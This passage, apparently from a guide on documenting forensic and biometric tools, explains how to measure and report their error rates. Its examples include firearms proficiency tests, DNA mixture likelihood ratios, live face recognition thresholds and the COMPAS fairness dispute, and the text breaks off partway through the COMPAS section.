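Examiners did much worse on a commercial proficiency test in 2023. Collaborative Testing Services sent them four questioned bullets, none of which came from the known gun. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, set aside one easy bullet from a different type of gun. On the other three, 280 examiners gave 161 false identifications, 407 inconclusives and 272 eliminations. The false positive rate is 19% if inconclusives count as correct, 37% if they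 are excluded and 68% if they count as errors. The company scored inconclusives as correct because they were the most common answer.

An examiners' association investigated and confirmed that the errors were genuine. Some participants had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One, believing that their laboratory no longer allowed inconclusives, gave the nearest definite answer instead. The test was not a random sample of casework, and the marks varied between kits, so 19% isn't an error rate for the profession. The result does show that error rates below 1% can't be assumed.

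Examiners may answer "inconclusive" less often in real cases than in tests. Firearms examiners surveyed in 2022 estimated that they did so in about 20% of casework, according to Undark, while the share has exceeded 50% in studies. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips test items into ordinary casework, and examiners sometimes spot them. Scurich and the laboratory's staff reported in 2025 that examiners who had spotted a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". The evidence is thin, since only three of 11 examiners recognized test items of each type, and the journal has opened an investigation after complaints about the paper. If the effect is real, examiners reach definite conclusions more often in casework than in studies, and the studies' error rates may not apply to casework, however inconclusive answers are counted.

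### How far a measured rate can be trusted

An error rate from a finite test is an estimate, however inconclusive results are treated. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The standard interval for error counts is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. For *x* errors in *n* independent trials, the calculation has two steps.

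1. Raise the assumed true rate until a test of this size would produce *x* errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That rate is the upper limit.
2. Lower the assumed true rate until the test would produce *x* errors or more only 2.5% of the time. That rate is the lower limit.

The interval between the lower and upper confidence limits contains the true error rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. It runs from 0.41% to 1.03% for 20 errors in 3,000 trials, and from 0.01% to 2.9% for the single false positive in 190 trials in NIST's earlier example.

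When a test produces no errors, the lower limit is zero and only the upper one matters. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tool makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A tool with no errors in 60 trials could therefore still have a true error rate of about 5%. One error in 60 trials raises the upper bound to 7.7%. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

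(The rule puts the whole 5% on one side, because nobody is worried that the rate might be below zero. Software that calculates a two-sided interval will give 6.0% for zero errors in 60. A card should say which it uses.)

### Repeated trials on the same people

All these formulas assume that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help to predict another. Repeated images of one person break that assumption. Suppose a developer tests a face tool on six photographs each of ten people and finds no missed matches. Counting each photograph as an independent trial gives 60 trials and an upper bound of 5%. But whatever makes the tool fail on a face, such as a scar or an unusual skin condition, may affect all six photographs of that person. If the tool always succeeds or always fails on a given person, the developer has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper bound is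 26%.

Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure how alike the results for one person are with a correlation, *ρ*, which runs from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With *m* images per person, the effective number of trials is approximately

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If *ρ* is 0.5 in the example, the 60 photographs are worth about 17 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 16%.

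Different-source pairs have the same problem, because each person appears in many of them. Just 50 people make 1,225 possible pairs. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) compares several methods on simulated data with 50 people and five images each. Only a version of the Wilson interval, another standard method for proportions, contained the true rate as often as it should have under every condition. A developer who uses bootstrap resampling should resample people, with all their images, rather than single images.

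In the firearms proficiency test, the answers clustered by examiner. About 62 of the 280 examiners (22%) made at least one false identification, and together they made more than 160, so an examiner who was wrong about one bullet was usually wrong about all three. This is unsurprising because the three bullets came from the same gun, but it means the 840 answers provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent trials.

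The FBI/Ames errors were also clustered. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and two of them made four each. Monson and colleagues therefore rejected the exact binomial interval of about 0.43% to 1.08%. They used a model in which each examiner has their own error rate, which gave a slightly lower estimate, 0.66%, and a wider interval, 0.31% to 1.42%.

Cuellar and colleagues object that this ignores differences between guns, because some guns leave marks that are much easier to tell apart than others. Among 27 Beretta pistols of the same model, the share of different-gun comparisons that ended in elimination ranged from 26% to 86%. The cartridge-case test used only 37 guns, and they calculate that its 95% interval should include false-positive rates of 18% and higher, far above the published upper limit of 1.57%.

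The 18% is roughly the upper limit for no errors in 18 independent trials, as though 37 guns supplied only 18 separate pairs. This assumption is very pessimistic. The calculation uses the number of guns, the overall error rate and the study's design, but not the data on how errors were spread among the guns. A fair interval probably lies between the two. Monson and colleagues concede that their own interval is approximate, because it leaves out the effects of the gun model and the firing order. Cuellar and colleagues add that more than 30% of the planned data are missing, and no confidence interval corrects for that.

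### Comparing many groups

A model card with disaggregated results lets readers compare groups. A significance test gives the probability, called the p-value, of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were really alike. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when this probability is below 5%.

For a single comparison, that means a 5% risk of a false alarm. The risk grows with each further comparison. If a tool performs equally well for everyone and a developer makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is

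$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

Comparing each of the 72 cells in the earlier face recognition example with a fixed standard would produce three or four false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect. Developers who want to protect a small group may therefore do more harm than good if they correct for dozens of unnecessary comparisons. It is better to correct only for the comparisons planned before the test and to label the rest as exploratory. The card should also give the total number of comparisons, because readers can't judge a striking result without knowing how many unremarkable ones the developer left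 out.

### Reporting a difference between two groups

Suppose a face tool misses 50 of 1,000 people (5%) in a large group and 4 of 40 (10%) in a small one, with one trial per person. The Wilson intervals are 3.8% to 6.5% for the large group and 4.0% to 23.1% for the small one. The intervals overlap, but that is a crude test of whether the miss rates differ, and a reader needs an interval for the difference itself.

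The observed difference, *d*, is 5 percentage points. One standard method, due to the statistician Robert Newcombe, combines the two Wilson intervals. Write $p_S$ for the small group's rate and $l_S$ and $u_S$ for its limits, and use *L* in the same way for the large group:

$$\text{lower} = d - \sqrt{(p_S - l_S)^2 + (u_L - p_L)^2}$$

$$\text{upper} = d + \sqrt{(u_S - p_S)^2 + (p_L - l_L)^2}$$

The result runs from −1.2 to +18.1 points. A card could report it like this:

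> The tool missed 10% of people in the small group (4 of 40) and 5% in the large group (50 of 1,000). The difference is 5 percentage points (95% interval −1 to +18). The test was too small to show whether the tool performs equally well for both groups.

Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant. If a developer reported only "we found no significant difference between groups", many readers would take that to mean the tool treats both groups alike, although the data are also compatible with a miss rate 18 points higher in the small group. If the true rates were exactly 5% and 10%, Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, would fail to find a significant difference about 73% of the time at these sample sizes.

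If the small group had 400 people and the same 10% miss rate, the interval would run from 2.0 to 8.5 points, and the larger sample alone would make the difference significant. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass would be to test very few people from the group most likely to have a problem.

A developer who wants to claim equal performance has to show that any difference is acceptably small; failing to find a difference is not enough. Before the test, they state the largest acceptable difference, say 2 percentage points either way. They can claim equality only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that range. At miss rates of around 5%, this takes more than 900 people in each group, even if the two measured rates are identical.

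## Measuring tools that report a score or likelihood ratio

A tool that reports only "match" or "no match" gives the same answer for a clear pair and a doubtful one. DNA software and some systems for comparing faces, voices and fingerprints report a likelihood ratio (LR) for each case, such as 200 or 3 billion. Counting right and wrong answers is not enough to test these tools, because an LR of 2 that favours the wrong conclusion is a minor error, while an LR of 2 million could help convict an innocent person.

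### From likelihood ratio to odds

The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence (*E*) under two hypotheses. In a DNA case, the first (*H*₁) might be that the suspect contributed to the sample, and the second (*H*₂) that an unknown, unrelated person did.

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_1)}{\Pr(E \mid H_2)}$$

As in the earlier base-rate example, the LR multiplies the odds from before the evidence. Suppose other evidence puts the odds that the suspect contributed at 1 to 1,000, and the software reports an LR of 10,000. The odds become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If the LR should have been 100, the correct odds would be only 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

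Face and fingerprint software usually produces a similarity score, which a laboratory has to convert into a likelihood ratio (LR). The laboratory collects scores from pairs it knows to be same-source or different-source, estimates how common each score is in each group, and divides the same-source frequency by the different-source frequency. If 4% of same-source pairs score close to 0.70 but only 0.02% of different-source pairs do, a score of 0.70 becomes an LR of 200.

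*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer et al., 2024), a NIST review of the field's scientific foundations, concludes that no sample has a "single, true likelihood ratio", because the value depends on the hypotheses, the statistical model and the population data. Testers therefore can't check an individual LR against a correct value. But they know whether two test items share a source, so they can check whether a large set of LRs behaves as expected.

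### Discrimination and calibration

A tool discriminates well if it gives same-source pairs higher likelihood ratios (LRs) than different-source pairs. It is well calibrated if its LRs neither overstate nor understate the strength of the evidence.

In a test with 1,000 same-source pairs and 1,000 different-source pairs, a tool might give 200 of the same-source pairs an LR of about 100. If the tool is well calibrated, about two different-source pairs will get the same value. If 20 do, a reported LR of 100 from this tool corresponds to an actual LR of only about 10.

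A tool can have one property without the other. Multiplying all of a tool's LRs by 100 leaves the pairs in the same order, so discrimination doesn't change, but every LR is now a hundred times too high. (Calibration also matters for criminal risk scores, where it can conflict with equal error rates between groups.)

Calibration also limits how often a tool reports strong evidence for the wrong conclusion. A well-calibrated tool gives an LR of 1,000 or more to at most one in 1,000 different-source pairs, and an LR of a million or more to at most one in a million.

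### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The usual summary of both properties is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which researchers first proposed for voice comparison in 2006. Each test case receives a cost, which is small if the LR points the right way and grows as a misleading LR gets stronger. Cllr is the average of the mean cost for same-source cases and the mean cost for different-source cases:

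$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_{same}}\sum \log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR}\right) + \frac{1}{N_{diff}}\sum \log_2(1+LR)\right]$$

The first sum covers the same-source cases and the second the different-source cases. Here is a test with three of each:

| True answer | LRs | Costs | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 100, 10, 0.5 | 0.014, 0.138, 1.585 | 0.579 |
| Different source | 0.01, 0.1, 2 | 0.014, 0.138, 1.585 | 0.579 |

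Cllr is therefore about 0.58. A perfect tool would score 0, and a tool that always reported an LR of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, would score 1. A score above 1 means users would be better off ignoring the tool.

A more extreme LR lowers Cllr only slightly if it supports the right conclusion, but can raise it a lot if it is misleading. Raising the LR of 100 to a million would reduce the penalty for that case by less than 0.015. Lowering the misleading LR of 0.5 to 0.001 would increase its penalty from 1.6 to 10 and raise Cllr to almost 2.

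To separate discrimination from calibration, the tester keeps the cases in the tool's order but replaces the LRs with the values that give the lowest possible Cllr. In the example, only the two middle cases are in the wrong order, since a same-source pair got 0.5 and a different-source pair got 2. The best value for both is 1, which gives each a penalty of 1, and the other four cases have no penalty. The resulting Cllr, called Cllr-min, is 0.33 and measures imperfect discrimination. The remaining 0.25, called Cllr-cal, measures imperfect calibration. Six cases are far too few for a real test, because the procedure fits the replacement values to the test data. Multiplying all six LRs by 100 would raise Cllr to 2.02 but leave Cllr-min at 0.33.

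### What Cllr hides

A poor Cllr-cal does not show whether a tool overstates or understates the evidence. Cllr also penalises misleading evidence against an innocent person no more than equally misleading evidence in favour of a guilty one, although many courts would consider the first error worse. It describes performance at even prior odds. Some laboratories add an empirical cross-entropy (ECE) plot, which repeats the calculation for other prior odds.

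A good Cllr value is also hard to define. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems, 80 of which reported Cllr. The values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for voice comparison and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. They suspect that the choice of test data may explain more of this variation than the choice of method, and recommend testing different systems on the same public datasets. A Cllr of 0.3 for a voice tool is hard to interpret without a description of the test recordings.

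A Tippett plot shows the whole spread of LRs, usually on a logarithmic horizontal axis. One curve gives the share of same-source cases with an LR above each value, and a second curve does the same for different-source cases. In the worked example, the same-source curve is at two-thirds and the different-source curve is at one-third where the LR is 1, so a third of each kind of case gave misleading evidence. A defence lawyer should look first at the right-hand tail of the different-source curve, because it shows how strong the misleading evidence against an innocent person became.

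### The validation matrix

Didier Meuwly, Daniel Ramos and Rudolf Haraksim turned these measures into a validation guideline for forensic laboratories. Its central table, the validation matrix, pairs each performance characteristic with a metric and a criterion for passing. A companion article, *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* (Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly, 2016), fills in the matrix for a method that converts the scores of a commercial fingerprint system into likelihood ratios.

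The method was developed on simulated fingermarks and validated on marks from real cases. Three of the six criteria compare it with a simpler baseline. The main results are for marks with eight minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

| Characteristic | Metric | Criterion for passing | Result |
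|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cllr | No higher than the baseline's 0.16 on simulated marks | 0.14 |
| Discriminating power | Cllr-min, EER | No higher than the baseline's 0.145 and 3.7% on simulated marks | 0.14, 3.62% |
| Calibration | Cllr-cal | At most 0.1 higher on real marks than on simulated ones | 0.06, against 0.01 |
| Robustness | Size of the most extreme LRs | Less extreme than the baseline's | Misleading LRs up to 10⁹, against more than 10⁹⁰ |
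| Coherence | Cllr, EER | Both fall with every added minutia | Mostly met |
| Generalization | Cllr, Cllr-min, Cllr-cal, EER | At most 0.1 higher (5 percentage points for EER) on real marks than on simulated ones | Cllr 0.165, against 0.146 |

The method passed all six criteria, with a remark on coherence. There are reasons to disagree with that decision, and a reader can do so because the matrix lists the criteria beside the results.

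The robustness criterion required only an improvement on the baseline, so a misleading LR of a billion counted as a pass. The row is still worth including, because such failures can barely change Cllr. The eight-minutiae test included more than eight million different-source comparisons, so one misleading LR of 10⁹⁰ would add only 0.00002 to Cllr.

The method did not meet its criterion for coherence. Cllr fell from 0.50 with five minutiae to 0.074 with ten, but rose to 0.10 with eleven. The EER rose from 1.5% with nine minutiae to 2.2% with ten and 2.7% with eleven. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the fingerprint system, which switches to a different algorithm at ten minutiae, and argue that the method is coherent within each algorithm. That can't explain why the method did worse with eleven minutiae than with ten, since both use the second algorithm. The article also gives two values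 of Cllr for real marks with eight minutiae, 0.165 and 0.13.

All the same-source results come from 58 real marks that the researchers divided into smaller sets of minutiae, so the 387 comparisons with eight minutiae are far from independent. Fingerprint examiners supplied the true answers, and marks they could identify may be clearer than the ones a laboratory most needs help with.

The matrix supplies most of what a model card's metrics field needs for a tool of this kind. For the fingerprint method, the entry could read:

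> The tool reports likelihood ratios and has no decision threshold. For marks with eight minutiae, we required a Cllr of at most 0.25 and a Cllr-cal of at most 0.11 on casework marks. The results were 0.165 and 0.06, and the equal error rate was 2.4%. These results come from 387 same-source comparisons, all derived from 58 marks. The strongest misleading likelihood ratio in our tests was about 10⁹. We have not calculated confidence intervals.

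The results for five to twelve minutiae belong in the model card's quantitative analyses section. The pass criteria are an addition to the original template. Ramos and colleagues leave these criteria to each laboratory's policy but want them to be transparent and hard to change during validation.

### Face comparison on surveillance video

*Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video by multimodal feature pairing* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) tested three face recognition models on a 2015 proficiency test from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, with 17 comparisons between police photographs and surveillance video. Image quality and the choice of software both had large effects on the results. Eighteen human participants had taken the same test, with a Cllr of 0.46.

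| Model or group | Frames used | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Best result | Close to 1 |
| FaceNet | Best result reported | 0.8 |
| QMagFace | All frames, weighted by quality | 0.26 |
| QMagFace | Frames most like the photographs in pose, expression and similar features | 0.13 |
| Human participants | | 0.46 |

Using only the better frames generally lowered Cllr, and adding poor ones sometimes raised it. Converting scores to LRs also worked better with a reference set that matched the case in features such as pose than with random faces. A laboratory that calibrates its tool on clear frontal portraits should therefore not expect the same LRs to hold for a blurred profile. A program that sharpens faces by generating detail raised the images' quality scores but made Cllr worse, probably because some of the added detail did not belong to the person in the video.

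The 0.13 is weak evidence that the software beats human examiners. The researchers tried many combinations of model, quality measure and frame selection on the same 17 comparisons, and the best result from many attempts tends to overstate performance. With so few cases, one misleading LR of 1,000 would add roughly 0.6 to Cllr.

### How DNA mixture software works

Probabilistic genotyping software calculates likelihood ratios for samples that contain DNA from several people. Laboratories examine about twenty places in the DNA, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. An instrument produces a chart with a peak for each allele, and a taller peak means more DNA.

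Suppose the chart for one locus has tall peaks for alleles 11 and 14 and short peaks for 12 and 15. Several pairings could explain these peaks. The obvious one is that the person who contributed most of the DNA has alleles 11 and 14, and a second person has 12 and 15. When there is little DNA, an allele can also fail to appear or a stray one can turn up, and the copying process leaves small false peaks known as stutter. The software weights each possible combination by how well it explains the peaks.

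A simplified calculation shows how the weights become an LR. The suspect has alleles 12 and 15, and the software gives that pair a weight of 0.9 for the minor contributor. If each of the four alleles has a frequency of 10%, about 2% of people have the pair, and the LR for this locus is 0.9/0.02 = 45. The software multiplies the LRs for all the loci, so twenty loci like this one would give about 10³³. If the DNA were so scarce that the weight fell to 0.2, the LR for each locus would be only 10, and the total would be 10²⁰. Modelling differences also multiply, so two programs that differ by a factor of two in the same direction at each of twenty loci end up about a million times apart.

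Before running the software, the analyst chooses the minimum height for a peak to count, the number of contributors, the two hypotheses and the population database, according to Butler and colleagues. The developer has already chosen the statistical model. The software outputs a set of weighted genotypes and an LR. Some programs search the genotype combinations by random sampling, so repeated runs on the same file give slightly different answers.

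### How much the results vary

The LR for a true contributor should fall towards 1 as the total amount of DNA or that person's share of it decreases, as the DNA degrades, or as more people contribute, while the LR for a non-contributor should rise towards 1. Published studies have repeatedly found these trends, but Butler and colleagues point out that a trend doesn't show whether any particular LR is reliable.

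Comparisons that change only one thing are more informative. The NIST review describes four, by Riman et al., Cheng et al., Greenspoon et al. and Ward et al. STRmix, TrueAllele and EuroForMix are competing programs.

| Comparison | Samples | Agreement between LRs |
|---|---|---|
| Riman: STRmix in three laboratories, with identical input files | 265 profiles, one to six people | Over 92% within a factor of 10 |
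| Cheng: STRmix and EuroForMix | 129 mixtures, two to four people | 84% within a factor of 100, for true contributors without rare alleles |
| Greenspoon: STRmix and TrueAllele | 48 mixtures, two to four people | 52% within a factor of 100; 26% differed by a factor of 10,000 or more |
| Ward: one program, two DNA instruments | 30 samples | Almost a third differed by a factor of 10 billion or more |

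The high agreement in the first row is therefore weak evidence of how closely the results would agree if each laboratory had processed the sample itself. Ward's comparison involved a rapid testing device in a research setting, and NIST does not suggest using such devices for mixtures. Cheng's team also found a programming error in how EuroForMix handles stutter, which is a good reason to run more than one program during validation.

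Large differences don't always matter, since LRs of 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ would both be overwhelming evidence. Greenspoon's team judged that only 14 of its 152 comparisons differed in a way likely to affect the conclusion. But the team treated LRs between 1/1,000 and 1,000 as uninformative, while the verbal scale many American laboratories use describes an LR of 900 as "moderate support". The worst disagreement was over a minor contributor with degraded DNA in a four-person mixture. TrueAllele's LR favoured exclusion by a factor of more than 10 million, and STRmix's favoured inclusion by a factor of more than a million. Butler and colleagues, like the studies they review, find that programs diverge most on such low-level contributors.

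Calibration is difficult to check at these magnitudes. Confirming that an LR of a billion is well calibrated would take more than a billion tests on non-contributors, or a sampling method that concentrates on the rare profiles most likely to produce misleadingly high LRs. Riman's team ran 56,857 non-contributor tests in each laboratory, which is enough to detect whether LRs above 10,000 were much too common but provides almost no direct evidence about an LR of 10²⁰. This difficulty may help explain why van Lierop and colleagues found no DNA publication that reported Cllr. Vallone, Riman and Hannig's *Are Reported Likelihood Ratios Well Calibrated?* proposes another way to check calibration, a statistical test designed for such systems.

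### What NIST concluded about the public data

Butler and colleagues set out to use public data to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is. In their 2021 draft, they concluded that there was too little public data for an independent assessment. In the final version, published in December 2024, they say instead that the public data lack the necessary detail. They also drop the idea of an overall verdict, which would be impossible even with better data because there is no true LR.

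The review found 72 published studies of the software and 20 summaries of laboratories' own validation tests. Some summaries did not state how many samples the laboratory had tested, and many showed results only as graphs. The reviewers found no public information that clearly linked a laboratory's procedures to its test results. Proficiency tests were little help, because most used simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

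The review still calls probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for the task, provided the laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as those in its casework. Anyone assessing a case result needs access to those tests. PCAST set a similar limit in 2016, when the evidence covered mixtures of no more than three contributors.

NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft. Several laboratories replied that outside assessors had already reviewed their validation studies for accreditation, and they invited the NIST team to inspect the data privately. The team declined because a private inspection would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. That reasoning is fair, because a defence expert with a four-person mixture needs to see how the software performed on similar mixtures, and an assessor's approval doesn't provide that information.

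The Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR) in New Zealand, which develops STRmix, objected to the request for data, describing it as a call to publish "large amounts of partially processed data" (ESR, 2021). Even so, ESR released summary data for each DNA profile in several published papers, including a validation study by many laboratories. Critics had called that study a "valuable first step" and proposed further experiments, and Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2020) published a defence in response.

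NIST wants American standards bodies to agree on a common format for validation data, but the competing developers may not accept the same one. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, complained that draft guidelines from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods were built around STRmix. According to Perlin (2025), they used its terminology and left out other ways of measuring reliability. (The developers' disputes with defence lawyers over access to source code are a separate matter.)

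The review lists 14 pieces of information that an independent assessor would want for each test, and most would fit in a spreadsheet attached to a model card. They include the true number of contributors and the number the analyst assumed, the amount and condition of the DNA, whether the person of interest contributed, the reported LR, and the software settings. The list also includes the DNA profiles themselves, which laboratories should share only with the donors' explicit consent. Riman's team has already published the LRs from its three-laboratory comparison, so disclosure on this scale is practical.

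## Choosing and reporting the threshold

A score or likelihood ratio can express any strength of evidence, but police officers, judges and doctors usually have to choose between acting and not acting. If the score alone triggers the action, somebody has to set a decision threshold.

### What moving the threshold does

In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested the software that two British police forces use for live face recognition. About 400 recruits walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff a total of about 4,000 times. The testers then ran the video against a watchlist of 178,000 faces at five thresholds and estimated the results for a watchlist of 10,000.

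| Threshold | Listed people recognized | False alerts per unlisted passer-by, 178,000 faces | Estimate for 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.60 (default) | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

Suppose 20,000 people pass the cameras and ten of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. At a threshold of 0.64, the police would find about eight of the ten and get at most one false alert. At 0.56, they would find about nine and get 13 false alerts. A commander looking for a violent offender may accept the extra false alerts to find one more person, but the 13 people wrongly flagged gain little and may have to prove who they are. Those who run the searches often prefer the lower threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition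 technology* that British forces lobbied for a version of another face search system that produced more suspects.

### How the costs of errors set the threshold

Suppose a tool gives a probability *r* that a case is truly positive. Someone who acts on the case is wrong with probability 1 − *r*, and someone who does not act is wrong with probability *r*. If a false positive costs $C_{FP}$ and a false negative costs $C_{FN}$, acting has the lower expected cost when

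$$(1-r)\,C_{FP} < r\,C_{FN} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The fraction on the right is the best threshold if the tool is well calibrated. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use this rule to work out how common performance measures weight the two kinds of error. Accuracy weights them equally, which implies a threshold of 50%. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. Few people believe the two are equally bad, yet accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 conferences whose papers they surveyed.

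Other views of the costs lead to very different thresholds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high risk. Those ratios give thresholds of 28% and 6%. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which gives a threshold of 91%. A defendant with a 50% risk would be labelled high risk under either of the thresholds from Chouldechova's paper, but not under Blackstone's.

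The formula doesn't apply directly to a face-matching score, because the score is not a probability. To predict the number of errors of each kind, the police need a table like Mansfield's and an estimate of how many wanted people will pass the camera. They also have to decide whose interests count. A passer-by has no say in a police threshold, unlike a patient considering treatment for prostate cancer, who can weigh the risk of death against the side effects for himself.

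### What the card should report

Developers seldom know every user's base rates or how harmful each kind of error would be for that user. A card should therefore give both error rates at several thresholds, with the number of trials behind them, so that readers with different priorities can compare thresholds. Mitchell and colleagues propose an on-screen slider for this, and a printed card can use a table.

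The range of thresholds should cover those that people might reasonably use. The AUC covers every threshold, so it can favour a tool that does well only at thresholds nobody would choose. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss from errors over a limited range instead, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision.

The card also has to name the threshold in use, since a reader can't otherwise tell which row of the table applies. A developer can give only the default, so an organization that changes it should add its own entry. Here is an example with Mansfield's figures and an invented decision:

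> We use a threshold of 0.62 and a watchlist of up to 10,000 images. In tests at this setting, the system recognized 82% of listed people and gave fewer than one false alert per 25,000 passers-by. At the supplier's default of 0.60, it recognized 85% and gave about one false alert per 7,000. We chose the stricter setting because officers may stop anyone the system flags. The head of the unit approves any change, and we record it here with the date.

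The model card should also list the software's other settings, which can matter as much as the threshold. When Mansfield relaxed the rules for which faces the software would process, the recognition rate at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%, and the estimated false alert rate rose from 0.014% to 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000.

### Why a threshold can fail on a larger database

Every extra record in a database is another chance of a false match. Suppose a search makes *N* comparisons, each with the same false match rate (FMR). If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them produces a false match is $(1-FMR)^N$. For a person who is not in the database, the chance of at least one false candidate is therefore

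$$FPIR = 1-(1-FMR)^N$$

This is the full version of the approximation *N* × FMR given earlier. The results below assume that one comparison in a million is a false match.

| Records searched | Average false candidates per search | Searches with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 20 million | 20 | almost 100% |

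To keep the last column at 1%, an operator with 180,000 records needs a threshold that allows about one false match in 18 million comparisons. With 20 million records, the rate has to be one in 2 billion. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 6 billion independent comparisons without a false match. With the stricter threshold, the system would also miss more people who are in the database.

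In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the national police search software on about 180,000 images, while the police database holds more than 19 million.

Real comparisons are not fully independent, because some faces resemble many others and a database may hold several photographs of one person. The laboratory's 180,000 images came from about 116,000 people. False matches then cluster in fewer searches, so the share of searches with at least one is lower than the formula predicts, although the average number per search stays at *N* × FMR. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* also reports that a significant minority of search algorithms don't follow the formula. Some adjust their scores so that the false positive rate stays constant as the database grows, and only a test with full searches can measure their errors.

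Scaling results down to a smaller watchlist is also uncertain. Mansfield's estimate of 1 in 6,000 would mean about 500 false alerts among three million faces. The Metropolitan Police had about ten in the year of London deployments described earlier, and POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that the force used the same threshold. Mansfield's figure was based on twelve false alerts involving seven people, so a few unusual people could have distorted it. The cameras and software settings may also have changed. A card should give field results beside the test results when both exist.

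### One threshold, unequal error rates

A single threshold can produce different error rates across groups because the tool scores some groups less reliably. At a threshold of 0.56, Mansfield's test falsely matched 33 people, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, although Black people made 29% of the walks. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between groups and judged the software equitable.

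That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. None of the seven people falsely matched at 0.60 was white, although white people made 45% of the walks. If everyone had been equally likely to be matched, the chance of this would have been about 1.5%. This calculation proves little because it was made after seeing the pattern, but seven people are also too few for the lack of a significant difference to prove much.

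Error rates can also differ when a positive result is equally reliable in every group. The cause is the base rate, *p*. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive calls that are right (one minus the false discovery rate). As shares of everyone tested:

1. True positives are *p* × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate.
2. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, so false positives are *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
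3. The false positive rate (FPR) is that amount divided by the share of people who are truly negative, 1 − *p*.

This gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 300 |
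| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. If two groups have different base rates, no tool can have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both, unless it produces no false positives. Better programming can't remove this conflict, which applies equally to a judge who decides without software. Chouldechova notes that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

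### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The company Northpointe sold it at the time. COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1–4 low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the COMPAS program was biased against Black defendants. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrest records. They counted medium and high scores as positive, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

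| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
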